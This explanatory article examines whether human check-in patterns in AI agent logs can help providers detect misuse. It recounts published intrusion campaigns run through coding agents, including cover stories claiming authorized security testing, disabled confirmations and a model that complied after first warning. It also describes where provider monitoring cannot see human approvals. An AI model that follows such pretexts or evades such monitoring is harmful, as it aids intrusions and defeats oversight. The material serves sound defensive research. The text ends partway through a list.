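# Human check-in patterns in AI agent logs as a sign of misuse

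## What does an agent log record of its human supervisor, and who can read it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Some agents work for hours while a person steps in only occasionally to approve an action, answer a question or change the plan. Each such step is a check-in, and a check-in pattern is the number of check-ins, their spacing, the delay before each one and their content. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that an agent had largely run by itself, with people approving only a few of its steps. This raises the question of whether check-in patterns could help distinguish attacks from honest work.

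Suppose an agent scans a company's network for three hours and stops with a list of fourteen machines that run outdated software. A person types "proceed", and the agent starts testing whether it can break into those machines. The provider, which runs the model and receives the requests, has to judge whether the work is authorized. If the network's owner hired this person to look for weaknesses, cutting off the work does harm; otherwise, the work is an intrusion. The provider can't tell which from the word "proceed", since the person would type it in either case. Whether the rest of the check-in pattern helps depends on what the log records and whether the provider has the log.

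### From tool call to campaign

A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this scan on these addresses". Software around the model carries out the call and sends back the result along with the conversation so far, and the model writes its next call. In a small setup this software is one program on a laptop, while a larger setup uses an orchestrator, which splits a job into tasks, gives them to several copies of the model and stores what they find.

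A turn is the work an agent does from one human input until it next stops. A session is a connected stretch of work for one user or program, usually made up of many turns. A campaign is a set of sessions, possibly across several accounts, that serves one objective. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has similar layers. Customers can attach small programs, called hooks, that run once per session, once per turn or at every tool call.

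Sessions and turns in a log don't always match periods of work. According to Anthropic's logging reference for Claude Code, clearing the conversation creates a new session identifier, while resuming an old session keeps the old one. One afternoon's work can therefore appear as two sessions, and a session resumed on Monday can contain a weekend-long gap. Claude Code's detailed traces also count the wait for a permission decision as part of a turn's duration, so an hour's wait should make the turn an hour longer, even though the agent did nothing in that time.

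### Kinds of check-in

A per-action approval is a yes or no to one tool call. A session-wide grant also approves later calls of the same kind, so the agent stops asking about them. An answer responds to a question from the agent, such as which of two methods to use. An interruption stops the agent while it works. A new instruction redirects the agent, often right after an interruption.

Session-wide grants make check-ins hardest to count because one click can authorize a thousand later calls. The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking permission for each action, so a person who switches it on before starting may leave no check-ins in the log.

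How often an agent asks is largely up to whoever built it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products, mostly through public documentation, and found that 15 of them pause during the work to ask a person for approval. They sort these runtime approvals along six dimensions, and each of them would leave a mark on a log:

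- The object of the approval can be a single command, a batch of operations, a change to a file, a wider permission or a whole plan. The coding agent Devin asks a person to approve its plan and later to review the finished code, which gives two widely spaced check-ins where another product might produce dozens.
- Granularity is the unit that one decision covers: a command, a tool, a plan or the entire session.
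- The trigger decides when the agent pauses. Some products ask before every action. Others ask only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when an action would leave the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can touch.
- The response options range from a bare allow or deny to a choice that the software remembers, an edit of the proposed action or a written comment.
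- Fatigue mitigation covers the ways of asking less often. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. At that rate, a job that would have produced 100 prompts produces 16.
- The information on screen may be a bare "Allow this action?", the raw command, an explanation of the risk or a full view of the changes. A two-second reply means less if there was only one line to read.

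The first five affect the number or content of check-ins, regardless of whether the user is honest. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a more general version of this point in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They describe five roles a user can take toward an agent (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and argue that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities. A log with few check-ins may come from a covert operator who wants to stay out of the way, or from a product that seldom requests user input.

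The "proceed" in the opening case came at a decision gate, where the agent waits for a person before entering a new phase. The new phase was exploitation, the use of a flaw to get into a system. Approving a plan works in much the same way. Gates matter more for judging intent than ordinary permission prompts do, because a person who lets an agent move from examining a system to breaking into it has made a decision about the operation itself.

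### A sample log

The log below is invented. It fills out the opening case with the kinds of event that real products record.

| Time | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Person gives the opening instruction: map this network and list exposed services | Setup |
| 09:00:20 | Agent asks permission to run a network scanner | Setup |
| 09:00:30 | Person allows the scanner for the rest of the session | Setup |
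| 09:00:31 | Agent begins 1,140 scanner calls under that grant | Reconnaissance |
| 12:04:00 | Agent stops, lists 14 machines with outdated software and asks whether to test them | Reconnaissance |
| 12:10:00 | Person types "proceed" | Gate to exploitation |
| 12:10:01 | Agent begins testing the flaw, using the same scanner | Exploitation |
| 12:40:00 | Person interrupts: "leave out the mail server" | Exploitation |
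| 12:52:00 | Agent asks permission to read a password file | Credential access |
| 12:53:30 | Person refuses | Credential access |
| 13:00:00 | Agent delivers a report and the session ends | Reporting |

The opening instruction does not count as a check-in because it starts the agent rather than steering one that is already running. That leaves four check-ins: the grant, the "proceed", the interruption with its correction, and the refusal. Over a four-hour session, that is one check-in per hour.

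The gaps between check-ins shrank from 3 hours 9 minutes 30 seconds to 30 minutes and then to 13 minutes 30 seconds, a change that an average would hide. The person was nearly absent during reconnaissance and fairly active once the agent began interacting with other people's machines. The person replied after 10 seconds for the grant, 6 minutes for the "proceed" and 90 seconds for the refusal. The interruption has no reply delay because the agent had not asked for anything.

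A gap can include a delay in the person's reply. In the long gap, the agent stopped 3 hours 3 minutes 30 seconds after the grant, and the person replied 6 minutes later. The first period depends mostly on the size of the network and the speed of the scanner. Only the 6 minutes depend on the person, who could have been reading the list, making coffee or asking a client for permission.

The check-ins contain only a click, one word, a five-word correction and another click. The correction, which tells the agent to leave out a mail server, is probably the most informative line in the log. A professional tester might give that instruction because the contract excludes the server, but an intruder might give it because someone watches the server closely. The log does not include the contract, so a reader cannot tell from the log alone which reason applies.

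A monitor uses features like these to decide which sessions to flag. Suppose a rule flags every session in which an agent works alone for more than two hours and then starts exploitation after a one-word human reply, as in the session above. To judge the rule, a provider needs its detection rate, which is the share of malicious cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate cases it flags. To use made-up numbers, if the rule flagged 24 of 40 known attacks and 50 of 1,000 authorized operations, its detection rate would be 60 percent and its false-positive rate 5 percent. No published study appears to have measured either rate for check-in patterns.

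### Who holds the record

Few people have access to a log as complete as the sample. What a provider can see depends on whose software runs the agent.

| Where the record arises | Can the provider join requests into sessions? | Check-ins on record |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own coding product | Yes | Messages, interruptions and use of auto-approve |
| Agent that the provider hosts | Yes | Messages, interruptions and confirmations that the customer's side sends |
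| Customer's software, using the public API | Not reliably | Whatever the customer's software includes in a request |
| Customer's own logging | The provider does not receive this record | Individual decisions, their source and the wait before them |

A provider can see the most in its own product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish, including how long the agent runs and what makes people interrupt it. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people. For these users, the provider could in principle see most of the sample log's features. However, Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

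Provider-hosted agents come close to this. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes sessions that keep a timestamped history of messages, interruptions and tool confirmations. On the customer's side, only people with the Developer or Admin role can open the session viewer, according to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*. The timestamps record when the server finished processing an event, and an interruption can take longer to apply while tool calls are running, so they can overstate how long the person took to act. The status event that follows an interruption gives the same stop reason as a turn that ended naturally, so an analyst can't identify interruptions from stop reasons alone.

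The public API, which customers' own programs use to send requests to a model, gives the provider far less information. Anthropic states that it has "no reliable way to associate independent requests" into sessions of agent activity, so it studied API traffic one tool call at a time. Single calls can't give a check-in rate or the gap between two events, because both require knowing which calls belong together. The provider might be able to match requests by their shared text, since each normally includes the conversation so far. But an orchestrator can break that link by starting a fresh conversation for each task or shortening old ones, even if no one is trying to hide the activity. Using several accounts in one campaign would make matching harder still.

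It is hard to tell from the API even whether a human took part. Anthropic had Claude read each sampled tool call in its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and estimate whether a person was involved. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. A transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, for example when the agent's job is to moderate that person's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, and expects that no more than 80 percent of tool calls had direct human oversight.

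That bound can fail because an agent that looks autonomous through the API may have a human reviewer downstream whom the provider cannot observe, as Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the same study. Falsely detecting a human raises the estimate of human involvement, while missing a hidden reviewer lowers it, and the manual check could catch only the false detections. The classifications also do not separate live actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of tool calls appeared to be security evaluations, but Anthropic could not confirm this. The opening case has the same problem.

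The most detailed record of check-ins often goes to the customer and never reaches the provider. Customers can have Claude Code export its events to their own system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. Anthropic's reference lists an event for each permission decision, with the tool's name, the outcome and whether the decision came from a setting, a hook or one of several kinds of user response. Anthropic also documents an optional trace that times how long a tool call waited for permission, which is close to the reply delay in the sample log. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, offers something similar. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event that records whether a tool call was "approved/denied/aborted" and whether a setting or the user decided. Both products leave out the text of prompts by default but can still record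 their length, so "proceed" would appear as a seven-character message.

A company can use these logs to supervise its own staff or to find out whether a thief is using an employee's account. They are of little use to a provider whose customer is the attacker, because the detailed log, if one exists, belongs to that customer.

### Missing humans and apparent ones

An orchestrator can handle a human approval without sending any record of it to the model provider. If an attacker's own software ran the job in the sample log, it would store the scan results at 12:04 and show the operator a button. The operator would click it at 12:10, and the software would then open a new conversation with the model and ask it to test fourteen listed machines for a particular flaw. The provider would receive that request, with no "proceed" in it and no sign that anyone had waited. If the operator declined, the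 software would not send the next task, so the provider would receive nothing. At best, the six-minute delay would appear to the provider as a gap between two requests that it has no reliable way to connect.

Ordinary developer tools already keep approvals outside the model, so this takes no special skill. The software company Docker documents an agent server with commands to resume a paused session after a tool confirmation, toggle auto-approve, and add a message to a session's history without calling the model. A developer can build a legitimate product this way, and its human approvals may be as invisible to the provider as an attacker's.

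Readers of a log can also make the opposite error and mistake a program for a person. In an API request, "user" is a label for incoming messages, and any program can send messages under it. OpenAI's sample code for its hosted agents has an application post text under the role "user", regardless of who or what wrote it. A tool confirmation in Anthropic's hosted sessions records "allow" or "deny", the call it answers, a processing time and, for a denial, an optional message. Anthropic's example code for sending confirmations is a short loop that approves every pending call, so its log would be full of user approvals that no person had made.

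According to Anthropic's reference, Claude Code's logs can give a misleading picture of what the user did. Claude Code records a user-prompt event even for turns it starts itself. In an interactive session, when a user grants a permission for the whole session, the log records that click as a user decision but labels later calls under it "config", a label that also covers company policy and tools that need no permission. When a program runs Claude Code non-interactively, the log still labels later calls that match a saved permission as user decisions, so one choice can look like hundreds. Until a software update changed the label, the log recorded permission requests that failed for technical reasons as rejections by the user.

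Sometimes the approver is another model by design. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that Codex's Auto-review feature hands the final approval of certain actions to a separate reviewer agent. An analyst measuring human behavior from such a system has to remove the reviewer's decisions first, which is possible only if the log labels them correctly.

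## How did human approvals look in known malicious campaigns?

The most detailed public account of people supervising a malicious agent is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a campaign by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.) Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and banned the accounts as it found them. According to the report, the attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

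### Who decided what in the GTG-1002 campaign

The group built a framework around Claude Code that orchestrated sessions lasting several days. Each task the framework gave Claude looked legitimate by itself, and Claude never received the wider context.

People did most of the work in the first phase. They picked the targets, entered them into the framework, and falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. In the second phase, Claude surveyed the systems of several target organizations at a time with almost no human guidance.

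The first approval came in the third phase. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and checked that it would work. It then wrote up its findings for a person, who read them and approved the exploitation. In the fourth phase, Claude gathered passwords and other credentials inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed the credentials and authorized their use on further machines, particularly sensitive ones.

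Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, the theft of data. It searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value, and a person decided only at the end how much to take and keep. The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude had been writing throughout the campaign. Its notes let one operator continue another's work, and Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. The reply delays in one campaign may therefore come from several people, so it is risky to treat them as one person's habits.

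The human approvals came fairly late. By the time a person approved exploitation, Claude had already tested the exploit. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded data before a person approved the final list of data to take. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, treats such downloads as staging and places the human approval just before the data left. On either account, a monitor triggered only by that approval would have missed the break-in and most of what followed.

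Some of the approvals may also have been for quality control. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator could drop such checks once models became more reliable.

### How much time people spent

The estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" comes from Anthropic's 2025 news post, which has the same title as the full report. The full report gives no number of approvals, and Anthropic doesn't list the decision points. One guess at how Anthropic counted gives five: the choice of target, the approval of exploitation, the use of credentials, access to sensitive systems and the scope of the data theft. The choice of target wouldn't count as a check-in because it is an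 opening instruction.

Anthropic gives times for two stretches of work. To find and exploit a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human shares below are calculated from these ranges as the operator's time divided by the operator's and Claude's combined time. Anthropic did not publish these shares.

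| Example | Lowest possible share | Share at the midpoints | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 0.8% (2 of 242 minutes) | 3.8% (6 of 156 minutes) | 14.3% (10 of 70 minutes) |
| Database theft | 1.4% (5 of 365 minutes) | 5.0% (12.5 of 252.5 minutes) | 14.3% (20 of 140 minutes) |

The lowest share comes from combining the quickest review with the longest agent run, and the highest comes from combining the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the share would stay between about 3 and 5 percent in both examples.

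That is well below Anthropic's overall estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Both estimates could be right, because effort differs from time and the overall figure may include work outside these two stretches, such as choosing targets. But Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation behind either percentage, and in its news post it applies the 80 to 90 percent to "the campaign" as a whole.

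If each decision point took between 2 and 20 minutes, a campaign with four to six of them would take between 8 minutes and 2 hours of human attention. This calculation is illustrative and assumes that the two examples are typical. Many of the 30 targets probably needed less, because an attack that fails at the third phase never reaches the later decision points.

The ranges are too coarse to reconstruct a check-in pattern. Anthropic published no timestamps and didn't say how many cases the ranges are based on. It's also unclear whether "2-10 minutes" means time spent reading or the delay before a reply, though a provider could measure only the delay. In the previous section's invented log, an agent worked for about three hours and a person replied after six minutes. That fits the first example well, but the log was also consistent with an honest tester.

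### What exposed the campaign

Anthropic's only explanation of the detection is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", and it doesn't name the signal or the threshold. "Sustained" could refer to how long the activity lasted, how much of it there was or how often the same kinds of task recurred. Anthropic doesn't say that the timing of approvals triggered detection, or that anyone was monitoring it.

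The evidence of sparse human supervision came from the investigation afterward. Anthropic based its 80 to 90 percent estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The news post first said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

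All of this evidence concerns the agent's behavior. It shows that no person could have been choosing each step at several operations per second, but not when the approvals came or how long they took. It also doesn't show whether the activity was authorized, since a security firm running the same kind of framework with a client's permission could produce similar request rates.

Anthropic may have had other evidence of the approvals. The attackers used Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish. However, the attackers' own framework managed the moves between phases, so an operator could have approved one by clicking a button there, without sending Claude a message. Anthropic doesn't say whether operators gave approvals this way or through messages to Claude. It responded to the campaign with better classifiers for cyber misuse and prototypes for detecting autonomous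 attacks early, but its account of them doesn't mention check-ins.

### Attackers who stayed closer to the work

Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002 with a case from a few months earlier, which it calls "vibe hacking". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic wrote in November that humans in this operation "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

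The contrast is less sharp in Anthropic's August report, which says that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. The criminal had put standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads when it starts, along with a cover story about authorized security testing, much like the one GTG-1002 used later. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary in which the actor had "disabled confirmations". If the real sessions ran that way, they would contain few or no permission approvals, and a monitor that counted only approvals would classify the criminal as absent even if they sent many messages. Anthropic did not report the number of approvals or messages.

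Figures are available for a later attack on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit Security investigated and concluded that one person had run the attack with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 live sessions. That is an average of 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt.

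The attacker wrote about 121 prompts per agency. That is 20 to 30 times GTG-1002's four to six human decision points per "hacking campaign", if Anthropic uses that term to mean an attack on one target. The comparison is rough, because prompts, unlike decision points, can be trivial follow-ups, and the first prompt of a session isn't a check-in. Still, a rule that flagged long unattended stretches might well have missed this attacker, who stole hundreds of millions of records.

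The content of the messages might have been more revealing than their number. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier relays an account in which the attacker asked Claude to act as an elite hacker, and Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but later complied. A run of messages in which a user argues with a refusal is also a kind of check-in pattern, but a monitor has to read the messages to find it.

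### From chosen targets to scheduled jobs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider set of operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers include spies, criminals and political activists, and their involvement ranges from directing individual steps to leaving jobs to run on a timer.

The operations of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, spanned most of that range. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In some operations, Claude ran commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. The group also had automated workflows, including one in which agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People mostly stepped in to edit the workflows'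 written instructions. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

This makes it harder to recognize an attacker by a characteristic rhythm of check-ins, because the same group, with the same intent, would produce a log full of human decisions in one session and one with none in another. Editing a workflow's instructions is also a powerful way to steer the agent, since it changes what the agent does in every later session, but it may happen between sessions and leave no check-in in any of them.

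GTG-10007 left its agents running unattended for different kinds of work. Anthropic describes its operators as Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, who targeted about fifty organizations. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and later work among many other agents. Saved target lists and credentials let each session resume where the last had stopped. Separate workflows searched for flaws in security products around the clock. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected material from the web, including publicly accessible US military and government pages.

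The operators spent their time mainly building the tools and reading the results, and they joined in when a workflow had gained access to a network. Anthropic found that they did all of this hands-on work against victims in China, although their automated workflows had targets around the world. Human involvement seems to mark a change of phase here, as it did with GTG-1002, but a monitor looking for that change would have seen little of it in the automated reconnaissance of foreign governments.

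The third group, GTG-50014, involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. Anthropic places these intrusions near the autonomous end of its range. After breaking into a software company, one affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In a related theft, agents did nearly all of the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Anthropic again compares the method to vibe hacking, but here the term means that an operator sets a general goal and lets the agent keep trying until it succeeds, so the term is a poor guide to how often a person checked in.

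Some of these intrusions were also very short. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. If the affiliate had reviewed the agent's work every one to four hours, as GTG-1002's operators did in the exploitation example, the log would contain at most three approvals before the affiliate had full control, and possibly none. Anthropic doesn't report the actual number.

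Google's threat researchers have published cases with even less human involvement. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a framework of several agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A person first broke into an organization's cloud systems and assembled the framework, which then fixed its own technical problems and changed its network addresses without an operator. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* warned of intruders who repurpose agent frameworks built for penetration testing, the authorized probing of a system for weaknesses.

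Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a November attack that Google believes was the first to run from beginning to end without a human in the loop. Otto (2026) summarizes the account in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The agents in the system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", compare widely used software before and after a security fix, work out what flaw the fix repaired, write an exploit and run it. Data on a server used in the operation pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

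People were still involved, since someone built the system and its configuration file includes instructions for where to enter access keys for AI models. But these steps happen before the attack starts, so there would be no check-ins to time. The system also sends some requests to models that its operators host themselves, and no provider would receive those requests. A year earlier, Anthropic had considered Claude's unreliability an obstacle to attacks of this kind.

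### Whether sparse check-ins go with serious harm

Several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September 2026 report came from operations "where a human directed every step". Anthropic argues that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", because autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, while the operation's severity depends on many other things. This contradicts one possible reason to watch for sparse check-ins, the assumption that the most dangerous attackers leave their agents alone.

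Anthropic's remark implies that a rule flagging only long unattended stretches would miss some serious compromises. We can't calculate a detection rate from the remark, because Anthropic doesn't say which compromises it means or how many there were. But if, hypothetically, a person directed every step in four of ten serious compromises, the rule would catch at most 60 percent of them. The Mexican attack, with 32 prompts per session, suggests that the missed cases could be large.

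The remark is weaker evidence against a narrower hypothesis, that the useful signal is when in a campaign the check-ins happen. Anthropic observes that people have kept the decisions that matter most to them: which targets to attack, how to make money from the findings and whether the results are good enough. Two campaigns fit this pattern well. GTG-1002's operators gave approval before exploitation and data theft, and GTG-10007's usually joined in once a workflow had found a way into a network. An attacker who types often could still show the pattern if the agent always waited for a person before entering a new phase.

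Much of this human judgment happens outside the session, however. An attacker usually picks the target before the agent starts and sells the data after it has finished. Reviewing results is the decision most likely to produce a check-in, but any careful user of an agent does that too. The published attack cases can't show whether attackers review results differently, because they include no legitimate users for comparison.

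### Attacks missing from the record

All of these cases are attacks that somebody detected and chose to publish. Most come from Anthropic, which notes that it can only see how people use Claude. It also says that the September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Novel attacks in 2025 and 2026 were often unusually autonomous, so this selection probably makes sparse supervision look more common among attackers than it is.

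The way Anthropic found GTG-1002 may add to that bias. If sustained activity triggers detection, an agent that works for days against many targets is more likely to be caught, and so recorded, than a person who uses Claude for an hour at a time and directs each step. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) reports that researchers discovered what had happened in the Mexican case only after they recovered materials from servers the attacker controlled. Schneier relays a report that Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. Without those servers, the one case with published prompt counts, which involved frequent human input, might have stayed unknown.

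The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because attackers who run everything on their own hardware don't appear in a provider's logs, however much they automate. Google's November case shows that some attackers have already begun to use models they host themselves. It's hard to say which bias is larger, so a provider can't estimate from the published cases what share of malicious sessions have few check-ins.

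The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover romance fraud and other scams, covert influence operations and the online targeting of individuals. They include no intrusions run by an agent, so they don't show how humans approve an agent's steps in one. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that it looks at patterns in an actor's behavior "rather than isolated model interactions". Check-ins could be one such pattern, but OpenAI doesn't list them. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI also warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A provider might then receive the reconnaissance but not the exploitation, and the human's approval to move from one to the other could look like the end of an ordinary session.

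Security companies see attacks from the victim's side. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into systems on several platforms, and found that the agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Such traces can show that an agent carried out the attack, but they would seldom show whether a person had approved the next phase, because the victim has no access to the attacker's conversation with the model. To compare approvals across many attacks, researchers would need session records from model providers, and no provider has published a set of them.

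## How often do ordinary and expert users check in?

Researchers know much more about how legitimate users supervise agents than about how attackers do. The most detailed source is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Anthropic timed turns and counted interruptions in Claude Code, and examined a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API.

Anthropic timed a turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. Permission prompts aren't listed as ending a turn, so a user who approves each command by hand could check in a dozen times during a 40-minute turn.

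Most findings other than the durations depend on how Claude classified the data. Claude looked for signs of a human in each API call and estimated how complex the task was and how risky and autonomous the action was on a scale from 1 to 10. It also read samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code and grouped them by reason. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy constraints.

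The study covers only Anthropic's customers, from late 2025 to early 2026. Its API sample also overrepresents long jobs, because a job with 500 tool calls has 500 chances of entering the sample, compared with five for a job with five calls.

### How long agents work before they stop

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

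These rare long turns matter more than the median for detecting misuse. A turn in which an attacker's agent works alone for an hour is 80 times as long as the typical turn, but a large product also has many honest turns of that length, and a monitor has to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, puts a typical session at about four turns. If four were also the average, those sessions would contain 1.6 million turns, and 1,600 of them would be above the 99.9th percentile.

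In Anthropic's exploitation example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours. At the January peak, at least 99.9 percent of Claude Code turns were shorter than one hour. However, the attackers' framework split Claude's work into tasks, so those hours may have consisted of many short turns.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the makeup of the user base, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The newsletter Latent Space says the longest turns rebounded after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

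Turn length is also an imperfect measure of how much a person delegates. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that splits its work among subagents can finish sooner still, so turns can get shorter even as people delegate more. Before January, turn length rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes contributed to the rise, along with better models.

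### What changes with experience

New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, turn on full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some users may instead be turning off manual approval, which Claude Code requires by default, simply because they never liked it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

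The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so "experienced" users who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses an agent that much, rather than from what people learn through use.

So an expert's log would tend to have fewer approvals and more interruptions than a beginner's. Still, an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns, with about four turns per session, would interrupt only roughly once in three sessions. Many expert sessions probably contain an opening instruction, about three more messages and no other sign of a person.

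Anthropic also measured how much work the agent does in response to each message. It had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing how to program. A novice's prompt typically leads to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic found this gap in every kind of work it looked at.

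When one person used an AI agent to attack nine Mexican government agencies, the agent ran about five commands per prompt, close to the novice figure. The attacker wrote an average of 32 prompts per session, about eight times the typical number of turns. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's "actions" include reading and editing files as well as running commands. But a monitor designed to detect an absent human would have ranked this attacker as more involved than most honest users.

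GTG-1002's operators divided the work with Claude much as ordinary users do. On average, Claude Code users make about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. GTG-1002's operators picked the targets and approved new phases, and left most of the technical work to Claude.

### Why a session can't be compared with a campaign

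Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The lower figure is below the "4-6 critical decision points" that Anthropic reported for a GTG-1002 hacking campaign, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the spies supervised Claude more closely than Anthropic's employees did.

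The attackers' four to six decisions can't be compared directly with an employee's interventions per session, because a campaign can contain many sessions. If the campaign took ten sessions, an Anthropic employee working at the December rate would have intervened 33 times, several times as often as the attackers. If it took only two, the attackers made two or three decisions per session, which is close to the employee's rate. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

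Anthropic's count of staff interventions can include small corrections, such as telling Claude to use another file, but its count for GTG-1002 includes only critical decisions. Comparing the counts per hour of agent work would be fairer than comparing them per session, but Anthropic doesn't give session lengths for its staff.

### Harder tasks and the reasons for stopping

People supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. In the API sample, Claude detected some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic's examples of complex tasks are writing a compiler and autonomously finding zero-day exploits, which are ways to use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Finding such exploits is the sort of work a misuse monitor would look at.

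Since these percentages are upper bounds, at least 33 percent of the calls on complex tasks had no visible human involvement. Anthropic's two explanations are that approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

Autonomy scores alone also reveal little about intent. Automated checks on whether a system is still running scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A group of tool calls that built hidden ways to steal access keys also scored 8.0 for autonomy, but 6.0 for risk. The risky calls may have been tests, and Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions, not exact measurements.

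Agents themselves cause many of the check-ins. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic lists these common reasons:

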